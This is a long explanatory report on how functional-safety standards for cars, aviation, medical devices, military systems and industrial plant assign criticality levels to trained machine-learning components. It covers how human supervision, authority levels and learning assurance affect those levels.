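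A head-on collision can kill (S3), and many people drive on two-way roads almost every time they go out (E4). If the steering motor is too strong for the driver to resist, the event is C3, the sum is 10 and the function gets ASIL D. If the same model makes the same mistake in a car whose motor is so weak that 99 drivers in 100 would hold the wheel straight, the event is C1, the sum is 8 and the function gets ASIL B.

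Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the model errs. A model that misreads the road once in a thousand kilometres therefore gets the same ASIL as one that does so once in a million. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that the controllability class will generally rise to C3 once a car can drive itself, even if only in some conditions, because the people inside may be unable to take over. The steering function with ASIL B would then get ASIL D with no change to the model.

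Events without an ASIL are classed as QM (quality management), which means the developer follows its ordinary quality process and ISO 26262 adds no requirements. A QM event can still be fatal. For example, a fatal event has a sum of 6, and so is QM, if it occurs in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year and that nine in ten could control. Across a fleet of millions, as with the infusion pumps, such situations still come up often.

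Khastgir and colleagues note that carmakers are always under pressure to reach lower ASILs, because each step up adds development cost. Carmakers can legitimately reduce the demands on one component by splitting a requirement between independent components, which is called ASIL decomposition. They can also reduce those demands by judging that slightly more drivers would cope with a failure, but an outsider would find that judgement hard to check.

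### How far analysts agree

Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistent these judgements are with twelve specialists from North America and Europe, most of them from automotive suppliers. The specialists worked in three groups of four and rated two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes without reason. The groups worked in four rounds of 25 minutes, and some members changed groups after the first and third.

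In the first round, the ratings for hitting a pedestrian ran from ASIL A to ASIL C, and no two groups agreed. In the second, two groups chose ASIL C, which requires nearly the full rigour of the standard, and the third chose QM, which requires only ordinary quality control.

The researchers then handed out rules that tied severity and controllability to speeds and distances. In the third round, the groups again gave three different ratings for each event. In the fourth, all three settled on ASIL A for the braking event, though one rated its severity higher than the others did. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, yet exposure ratings also varied widely. The experiment was small and rushed, and the participants had little information about the pod, so it probably overstates the disagreement in a real project. But it does show that experience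 with the standard is not enough to make groups agree.

Agreement was much better in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,000 hazard ratings from industrial car projects. Two safety engineers reviewed every case independently and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations. Their task was easier because all the cases concerned one malfunction, unintended drive force, and they had first practised on the definitions and on difficult examples. They were also reviewing analyses that other engineers had already completed. Training people to interpret the classes in the same way seems to help a great deal, though a team can still agree on a wrong reading of C2.

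Wu and colleagues also had nine language models, including GPT-5.5, rate the cases. The models were good at identifying who was at risk but poor at assigning levels. The best score for ASIL was 0.26 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 15 to 41 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an analyst who uses a model to draft ratings should check the QM ratings most carefully.

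Risk estimates for industrial plant show a similar spread. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, working from the same documents. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report large differences in how often the teams expected the same accidents to happen. The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, which is useful for deciding where to spend money first. But a SIL depends on the frequency itself, so two teams whose estimates differ by a factor of ten will be one level apart.

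After Buncefield, British fuel depots sent their LOPA studies to the regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) tabulated 15 of them. Eleven recommended SIL 2, one recommended SIL 1 and three recommended no SIL. The review also gives the failure probability that each study's own figures would allow. Of the eleven studies that chose SIL 2, only two had a figure in the SIL 2 band. Four needed SIL 1, four needed less than SIL 1, and one needed SIL 3. This suggests that many of the analysts treated SIL 2 as a sensible default and did not derive it from the calculation. Because the depots differed, the results don't show whether analysts would agree about the same tank.

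Chambers and colleagues thought recommending rated protection was a good position, given how poor the data were. In many studies, the failure probability for the operator's response to an alarm was 0.1, a figure copied from a standard without evidence from the site. Chambers and Pearson later met an engineer who did not know where the company's error probabilities came from, only that it had always used them.

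### Why the levels do not convert

SIL 3, ASIL D, DAL A and Class C measure different things, although suppliers are often tempted to treat them as roughly the same. For example, software whose failure could kill one person is Class C in a medical device if nothing outside the software prevents the death. In an airliner, the death of one passenger is normally a hazardous failure condition, which gives DAL B. In a car, the severity is S3, and the result can be anything from QM to ASIL D. In a plant, the function may need SIL 4 or no SIL at all, depending on how often the danger arises and what other protections are in place.

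Comparing hardware failure targets makes converting between ASILs and SILs look easier than it is. ISO 26262 sets a target for ASIL D of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures an hour, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. That target covers only random hardware faults, not a trained model's errors.

According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), a deeper difference between the two standards is that IEC 61508 treats how much risk a function should remove and how reliably it performs as separate matters, while ISO 26262 combines them when analysts determine an ASIL. An engineer who knows only that a function has ASIL D cannot infer how much risk a plant would need it to remove.

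All this is expensive for a company that wants to sell one model in several industries. For example, a company that supplies a person detector to a robot maker might want to sell it to a carmaker and a manufacturer of patient-lifting machines as well. It can reuse its code, its training records and some of its tests. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the consultancy Gofore, says that components developed under IEC 61508 can be reused across sectors, often after assessment by an outside body. Such a component can be given a systematic capability, which rates from 1 to 4 how well its development guards against built-in mistakes. Genorma's listing says that the third edition clarifies how this rating differs from the SIL that a function requires. The buyer still has to show that the whole function reaches its SIL.

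The company cannot reuse the level for the carmaker or the lifting-machine manufacturer. The carmaker needs an argument under ISO 26262, based on its own hazardous events, and the lifting-machine manufacturer needs a safety class under IEC 62304. Each will probably want its own assessor to review the evidence, so the company pays for much of the same work three times.

A carmaker that reuses a trained detector from a factory also loses some of the evidence gathered there. Braband and Schäbe require every copy of a learned system to operate in surroundings similar to those it learned from, and results from a brightly lit factory are little guide to how the detector will perform on wet roads at night. If the carmaker retrains the detector on road scenes, the factory results no longer apply to it.

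## How a component's authority and human supervision change its level

A model that recommends a drug dose to a nurse and a model that runs the pump itself can both cause a patient's death, but the nurse has a chance to reject a bad recommendation. Authority is the degree to which a component's output takes effect without a person or another system being able to stop it. The schemes described so far mostly account for authority indirectly. Carmakers, for example, estimate how many drivers could hold the wheel straight. The US military and EASA both classify authority separately from severity, but they use the result in different ways.

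### The military control categories

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), rates software by combining the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. Like the aviation and medical schemes, it does not use failure probabilities to rate software.

There are four severity categories. A catastrophic accident causes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical accident causes a permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put three people in hospital. A marginal injury makes someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible injury causes less than a day of missed work.

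The degree of control has five categories. Suppose an army supply truck carries a trained model that recognises obstacles:

1. **Autonomous.** The model steers and brakes, and nothing else could detect a mistake and intervene in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The model drives, but an independent safeguard, such as a laser scanner wired to the brakes, has time to act. A display that tells a driver to brake immediately also belongs here, because an accident may follow if it fails.
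3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** The model proposes a manoeuvre and somebody has to confirm it. Redundant, independent safeguards also cover each hazard. Information used for critical decisions belongs here if it has similar backup.
4. **Influential.** The model marks rough ground on a planning map. Operators use the map, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact.** The model counts potholes for the maintenance budget.

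Engineers look up the two categories in a matrix to find the software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

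At index 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software plays no part in safety.

If the software could kill someone, its index is 1 in both of the top two categories. The laser scanner therefore does not reduce this work for the truck's developers, even though it makes the truck safer. To reach index 2, they would have to add redundant safeguards and require a person to confirm each command, rather than just giving a supervisor a stop button.

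A developer can still leave the tasks for index 1 undone or incomplete, but the software's contribution to risk is then recorded as high, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A user representative has to agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

Advice from a trained model fits these categories poorly. Suppose a military hospital uses the opioid model described earlier only to recommend a flow rate, and a nurse types the rate into the pump. A tenfold error could kill the patient, so the recommendation is safety-critical information, which suggests Category 3. But that category requires several independent safeguards, and the nurse is the only one.

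Category 2 is the more cautious choice and gives index 1. An analyst could instead choose Category 4, which gives index 3, because the nurse makes the decision. But Category 4 assumes that nobody has to act to prevent the accident, and here the nurse has to reject the bad rate. It is also meant for "safety-related" information, a term the standard defines by marginal or negligible harm, although the matrix has an entry for Category 4 software that could kill. Whether anyone analyses the design and code therefore depends on how much the analyst trusts the nurse to reject a bad rate.

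### Is there a newer edition?

The 2012 edition is still in force, with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 amended text as the most current version. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a test centre safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to it.

The amendment concerned harm to civilians. A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon briefing on the standard's future, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. An edition F would follow only if the responsible working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. The Pentagon could instead cancel the standard and adopt a civilian one.

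*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, reports that AI is on the list of topics for edition F. The office had already started updating its own software safety regulation for AI, including the criteria for control authority and the amount of work. Mutuel thought the current safety requirements were probably not suited to AI systems.

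### EASA's AI levels

EASA's scale describes how a person and an AI system share decisions. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval, and gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) announced a proposed third issue of the paper that extends the guidance to Level 3. Comments on it closed on 12 August. EASA's paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities also includes Level 0 (EASA, 2026).

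| AI level | What the system does | Authority left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct user |
| 1A | Helps a person obtain or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions that the user can check and stop, such as an automatic landing | Full |
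| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks, like a virtual co-pilot | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can override it when alerted, as with one operator for a fleet of drones | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

The level applies to the whole AI system. It is based on the most the system can do and does not change during a flight. A landing aid that usually only advises, but can also land the aircraft itself, is therefore always at least Level 2A. If the developer is unsure between two levels, EASA expects the higher one. Mutuel presented a similar scale for army systems and expected developers to seek approval for systems up to 3A, the highest level at which a person can still override the system.

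The DAL comes from the severity of the failure conditions, not from the AI level. EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality and points out that even a Level 1A system could be safety-critical. EASA currently accepts no learned items at DAL A or B.

Developers use the AI level and the DAL together to find out which assurance objectives they have to meet. Each objective has a minimum AI level, so some apply from 1A upwards and others only from 1B, 2A or 2B. The DAL determines whether the objective is compulsory and whether the developer has to satisfy it with independence. Suppose DAL C applies to both a display that highlights obstacles on a taxiway and a system that steers the aircraft around them. The steering system has to meet every objective the display does, plus those that start at Level 2A.

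The military matrix merges authority and severity into one number, so low authority can offset high severity. In EASA's scheme, the taxiway display would have to meet fewer objectives than the steering system, but it would keep DAL C. EASA's scheme seems better for advisory models, because readers can still tell from the rating how much harm a wrong answer could do.

Human supervision can still lower a system's development assurance level (DAL), because engineers may count on the pilots when they classify a failure condition. The system could then have a low DAL because of the pilots and also avoid some objectives because the pilots keep full authority. Neither reduction is justified if the pilots don't notice the system's errors.

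Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on EASA's proposed rules, reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers. The association warns against rules that might seem to grant an AI system even limited authority in safety-critical work. That position would rule out Level 2B and above. But banning formal authority would not stop a pilot from accepting a bad suggestion from a Level 1B system.

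### Autonomy, severity and capability

A component's autonomy is distinct from the severity of its failure and from its capability, meaning how well it performs its task. A controller that dims the cabin lights can be fully autonomous, but its failure would normally do no more than annoy the passengers. A model that points out tumours to a radiologist cannot act on its own, yet a patient may die if both the model and the radiologist miss one.

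A high benchmark score does not normally justify a lower criticality level, because better performance changes neither the severity of a failure nor the control category. If the opioid model becomes more accurate, for example, the nurse still has the same power to reject its advice.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, EASA's proposed third issue would make an exception by letting a developer lower the required assurance level by one if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. The exception seems reasonable for a warning system that prevents many more accidents than it causes, since excessive assurance costs could keep it off aircraft. But the developer would have to show that the whole operation is safer, taking into account how pilots behave once they rely on the system.

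A more capable model can change how carefully people check it. In an invented example, a model gives dangerous advice once in 100 cases, and its wary users catch nine errors in ten, leaving 1 uncaught error per 1,000 cases. A better model errs only once in 500 cases, but its users trust it more and catch only four errors in ten, leaving 1.2 uncaught errors per 1,000 cases. A real improvement in the model might easily outweigh the loss of attention, but an accuracy test of the model alone would not show whether it did.

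### Will a competent person catch the error?

Advisory systems tend to get low ratings because engineers expect a qualified person to notice when the advice is wrong. As at the petrol depot, that person would have to catch nine errors in ten to justify lowering the SIL by one, whereas catching half would only halve the risk.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. Radiologists with different amounts of experience rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. With each image they saw a suggested category, presented as the output of an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category much less often when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced group was misled least.

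These readers were qualified and could have reached the right answer from the mammogram alone, so access to independent evidence does not guarantee that people will use it. But this was a reading experiment with planted errors, and radiologists in a clinic may take more care over a real patient. The result is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead specialists, but it doesn't show how often a nurse with an infusion pump or an operator supervising a truck would catch errors.

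People catch many errors when they have enough time, independent information and suitable training, and the standards already require some of these conditions. In MIL-STD-882E, a display that prompts an operator to act qualifies as semi-autonomous only if the operator has enough time to respond. On the army truck, a supervisor at a remote screen might need four seconds to notice a mistake and press stop. If the model fails to recognise a fallen tree 30 metres ahead, the truck reaches it in about eleven seconds at 10 km/h, but in under three at 40 km/h. The supervisor is a safeguard only at the lower speed, even before braking distance is counted. The army could therefore change the truck's real control category by raising a speed limit, even if the model stayed the same.

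Independent information is most useful if people form their own view before they see the model's answer. A nurse who first works out the dose from the patient's chart can compare it with the recommendation, but one who starts from "10 millilitres an hour" and asks whether it looks plausible may have nothing to compare it with. In its conference paper, EASA makes a similar distinction for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. It accepts that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. However, a full check may use up most of the labour the tool was meant to save.

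Training alone has the weakest support as a safeguard. MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures, training, signs and protective equipment last among ways to reduce risk, below warning devices and engineered safeguards. It advises against relying on them alone where an accident could be catastrophic or critical. The radiology results fit this ranking, since the more experienced radiologists did better but still followed many wrong suggestions.

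EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It expects developers to plan for training, alerts, overrides and recovery, and advises authorities to check whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. Mutuel recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers examine a system's software and the people who control it for four kinds of unsafe action: failing to act, taking a harmful action, acting at the wrong time, and continuing too long or stopping too soon.

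For the infusion pump, the nurse might accept an overdose, reject a correct rate, or correct a wrong one after the patient has stopped breathing. The engineers then look for the causes of each error. They may find that the screen shows the recommendation before the patient's chart, or that one nurse has twelve pumps to watch. They can fix problems like these more easily than a cause described only as "nurse error". However, STPA does not show how often the nurse would catch a mistake.

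A manufacturer that wants credit for human supervision could test it by planting errors in a realistic simulation. If nurses caught 29 independent errors in a row, the manufacturer could be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least nine in ten under those conditions. Planting 29 errors is manageable, but normal working conditions are hard to reproduce. Nurses who know about the test will probably look harder than usual, whereas in normal use they, like the excavator driver, may check less carefully after months without an error.

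## What each level requires, and what it can require of a trained model

For a developer, a criticality level mainly determines what work is required. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, divides this work into objectives, which makes aviation's requirements the easiest to count. Each objective is something the developer must show to be true, for example that the source code matches the detailed design. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking.

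| Level | Objectives | With independence | What the level adds to the one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | Plans, overall requirements, tests against them, version control, quality assurance |
| C | 62 | 5 | Reviews of detailed design and source code; tests that run every statement |
| B | 69 | 18 | Tests that take every decision both ways; checks that the design suits the aircraft's computer |
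| A | 71 | 30 | Tests that show each condition in a decision has an effect; checks on machine code that the compiler added |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. At Level D, the developer tests the software against its overall requirements and need not review the code. At Level C and above, someone must review the code and account for every line. Level A has two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more of its objectives must be met with independence.

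The excavator's stop function shows how the number of tests grows with the level. Suppose the code stops the machine if the detector reports a person, the person is closer than five metres, and the machine is moving. A single test in which all three conditions hold will run every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B needs a second test in which the code does not stop the machine. Level A needs four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different condition fails each time and the other two hold. Those four tests would catch a missing condition or an "or" typed instead of "and".

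Developers have to derive these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

The step between Levels C and D is large, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* notes that software often gets Level C when something between the two would match the risk better. EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, has a working group drafting a lighter standard for drones and other lower-risk aircraft.

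Medical software follows a similar pattern under IEC 62304. At Class A, the manufacturer writes requirements, tests the finished software and controls changes. Class B adds an architecture, checks on each unit and tests of the units working together. Class C adds a detailed design for every unit.

IEC 61508 instead has tables that grade each technique at each SIL. Running every statement during testing is "recommended" at SIL 1 and "highly recommended" from SIL 2. The four-test method is highly recommended only at SIL 4. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to justify the omission. The assessor's independence also increases, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

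### Does more work mean fewer failures?

Nobody can answer this by measuring the failure rate of the most critical software. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below a target, a developer needs a failure-free run so long that software at the target rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, λ*T* must be about 3. For a target of 10⁻⁹ an hour, *T* is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years on one machine.

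NASA researchers Butler and Finelli described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered running several separately written versions and taking a vote on their outputs. The calculated reliability is excellent only if the versions fail independently, and showing that by experiment would take about as long as testing a single version.

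Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what an observer should believe after a failure-free run. An observer with no prior view of the software who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly even odds of surviving the next 1,000. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the software will run for a billion hours without failing must have been nearly that confident before the test.

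This limit also applies to trained models, because enough test images are hard to get. Nobody has recorded 3 × 10⁹ hours of varied flying, and a simulator that generates the images may leave out the same rare conditions as the training set. Processing the images would be feasible, since a model can process stored images much faster than an aircraft can fly. At ten images a second, 3 × 10⁹ hours is about 10¹⁴ images, which a thousand computers, each processing 10,000 images a second, would finish in about four months.

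The levels therefore depend on the belief that a more careful process leaves fewer dangerous mistakes, but there is little direct evidence for this. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (2000), Dupuy and Leveson applied the Level A coverage test to a satellite's control software and found important errors that ordinary functional testing had missed. However, Andy German, of the British defence company QinetiQ, reported in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) that analysts who re-examined aircraft code found no clear difference in the rate of remaining anomalies between Level A and Level B.

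The levels could still be useful despite German's result, since many anomalies are harmless and Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. Comparing A with D would be more informative. Airliners also have a very good safety record with Level A software, although this is partly due to redundant equipment and trained pilots. When software has contributed to fatal airliner accidents, it has usually done what its requirements specified, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The process seems effective at making code match its requirements but less effective at finding errors in those requirements.

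The traditional process is a poor fit for trained models. Much of a model's specification is in its training examples, so mistakes are most likely in specification, where the process has its weakest record.

### Objectives that lose their meaning

Much of DO-178C applies to a trained model. Of the 71 objectives at Level A, 21 concern planning, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority, and a team can meet them whatever it is building. The program that runs the model on the aircraft's computer is also ordinary software, which people can review line by line.

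The objectives that connect code to requirements are the first to cause difficulty. In hand-written landing software, a reviewer can point to the lines that correct for a crosswind and name the requirement they satisfy, or start from a line and ask why it is there. A trained network contains numbers called weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these weights, which limits direct tracing between requirements and implementation. If a runway model has learned to rely on the colour of the grass, a reviewer will not find a line of code that shows it.

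Structural coverage, the measure of how much code the tests run, also stops being informative. A network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. A developer could reach full coverage by testing the runway model on one clear picture in good weather, without testing it in fog.

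Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one in the aircraft. The conversion may round the weights or change the order of calculation. If this makes the model behave even slightly differently, the original tests did not measure the behavior of the model in the aircraft.

These problems hardly arise at Level D, which does not require developers to trace the code or measure how much of it the tests cover. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used this level for a function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, the training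 data and the test results, and the FAA agreed with Collins on a method for showing compliance.

The altitude function was a sensible first case, but an easy one. The algorithm that the network replaces can presumably supply the right answer for almost any input, so engineers can generate as many test cases as they like. A runway detector has no such reference, so people have to determine the correct answer for each image, and they may disagree about where a snow-covered runway begins.

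### What learning assurance adds

EASA uses learning assurance, which extends the usual checks on code to the data and training. Its 2024 concept paper defines this as planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle data not used in training, and remain reliable when conditions vary.

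For the runway model, developers would first define the intended operating conditions: runway widths, camera heights, times of day and weather. They would derive the data requirements from these conditions. If the model has to work on wet runways at dusk, the data must include enough correctly labeled images of them. The team would keep separate sets of images for training, adjusting the model and final testing.

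The team would also record how it produced each version, from the raw images to the finished weights. These records restore some traceability, though of a different kind. If the model places a runway fifty metres too far left, an investigator can find out which images the team used to train it, but the records may not explain the error.

After training, the developers measure performance on the final test images, including difficult and slightly altered ones. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a calculated limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than in testing. The developers then convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that its behaviour has not degraded. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds another V for the data and the model, so the diagram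 looks like a W.

A generalisation bound is easy to misread when the test images are not independent. If a model made no errors on 10,000 independent images, its developers could be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate was below 0.03 per cent. But if the images came from only 20 landings, consecutive frames would show the same runway in the same light. For many purposes the developers would then have only 20 observations, and they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of landings would go wrong.

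The guidance leaves much of the method to the developer. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives, but regulators have no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Until assessors agree on what is good enough, two companies could therefore claim to have met the same objective with evidence of very different quality.

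Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a more basic concern, that the draft industry standard focuses more on how people develop a model than on evaluating the finished one. In meetings with industry, the FAA described properties it expects developers to turn into requirements and then demonstrate. These include how closely the outputs match the correct answers, how much error to expect in use, how confident the developer can be in that estimate, and how much a small change in the input alters the output. Developers also have to show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs and describe what the model does outside that range.

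The FAA's preference makes sense for a technology with no record linking careful development to few failures, but it is subject to the limit that Butler and Finelli described. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly without a failure for a thousand years to demonstrate Level A's 10⁻⁹, ten years for Level B's 10⁻⁷, and five or six weeks for Level C's 10⁻⁵. Measurement could therefore provide much of the evidence for a Level C model but very little for a Level A one.

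### The ceiling in aviation

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a draft industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first issue limited to supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers still carry out the functional hazard assessment, but they cannot use the standard if the assessment leads to a level above C. The committee's reason is that the technology is new. The first issue also excludes security and human factors.

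The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These views are consistent only if the requirement permits errors. If a runway model is required to find at least 9,999 runways in 10,000 and does so, it is "correct" even though it will sometimes miss one. The safety engineers have to ensure that the aircraft can survive the miss.

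Publication has slipped several times. In August 2025, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report then gave the third quarter of 2026. The committee's current page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

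EASA similarly accepts no learned items at Level A or B. Its reasons are that aviation has little operating experience with EASA's guidance and that there is still no accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it accepts only Level D. It also does not let developers reduce the level of individual items within the machine-learning part of a system.

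For the software that air traffic services use on the ground, the draft standard covers one level above the highest that EASA will accept. A supplier could therefore follow the standard at that level and still have EASA refuse its application.

EASA began turning its guidance into rules with proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA told Halldale that the proposal sets boundaries by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and preventing safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers could still retrain a model offline and release the new version through a controlled change process.

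The proposal is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried that ED-324 might not be ready in time to support this rulemaking, and the later delays suggest that the worry was justified. In the meantime, manufacturers can apply under special conditions that EASA agrees to for each project.

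### Cars and industrial plant

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a form it uses for guidance that may later become a full standard. It works alongside ISO 26262 and draws on ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that has not malfunctioned but is not good enough for the situation. For example, a lane detector might mistake a repaired crack for a lane line even though its hardware is working and the program has run as written.

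Under ISO/PAS 8800, the carmaker derives safety requirements for the model from the hazards of the whole vehicle, sets requirements for the data, tests the trained model, and keeps checking it after release. It then uses the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The ASIL still comes from ISO 26262. Unlike aviation guidance, ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't limit the criticality level at which a trained model can be used, so a carmaker may propose one for an ASIL D function if it can persuade its assessor. Carmakers therefore have more freedom, but the result depends more on the assessor's judgement.

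For industrial equipment, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. Usage levels describe the part that AI plays in the system. The excavator could have AI at all of them:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the excavator |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make its decisions | Detects a person and triggers the stop |
| A2 | In the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
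| B1 | Helps develop the safety system, and can shape its decisions | Generates part of the stop program |
| B2 | Helps develop the safety system, but cannot shape its decisions | Suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | Steers the bucket, so that the stop has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety system and kept from affecting it | Counts the loads |

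Technology classes describe how well engineers can check the AI. For Class I, existing safety standards are enough. For Class II they are not, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods for showing that it has them. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be Class I. A person detector is more likely to be Class II, provided its makers can define its operating conditions and test it properly.

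Using both scales separates how much the AI can affect safety from how well it can be checked. A Class III model that counts bucket loads raises no safety objection if it cannot affect the stop. The same model used at A1 would have no recognised route to approval. But the classes depend on the available methods, so a model could move from Class III to Class II if researchers found a better way to test it.

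TR 5469 contains advice but no requirements. The companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. Neither it nor the new edition of IEC 61508 has been published, so developers must use the 2010 edition, which advises against AI for fault correction. Braband and Schäbe argue that this advice concerns AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. In their view, a model that performs the safety function itself is a different case. Their reading is plausible, but a cautious assessor could disagree.

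### Spending part of the failure allowance

The petrol depot example drew on a proposal by Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They propose allocating part of the allowance for random failures to a learned model's errors, because such a model is statistical.

They illustrate this with a SIL 1 function that may fail in at most one in ten demands. The hardware gets half of the allowance, 0.05, and the model gets the other half. The model's half has to cover both the errors it is expected to make and the uncertainty in what it learned from a limited sample:

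α + 2γ ≤ 0.05

Here α is the probability of a dangerous error, calculated from cautious estimates of the model's two parameters, a mean and a spread. γ is the chance that either estimate is still not cautious enough. Braband and Schäbe choose 0.025 for α and 0.0125 for γ.

Suppose the petrol depot's camera turns each picture of a tank into one number, and full tanks give readings around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The system closes the valve whenever the reading is below a threshold. If these figures were exact, a threshold of 60 would miss about 2.5 per cent of full tanks. If the figures came from only 30 pictures, the cautious estimates would raise the threshold to about 66, compared with about 61 for 1,000 pictures. A developer with little data can therefore still meet the safety target, but the higher threshold will stop more deliveries to tanks with plenty of room.

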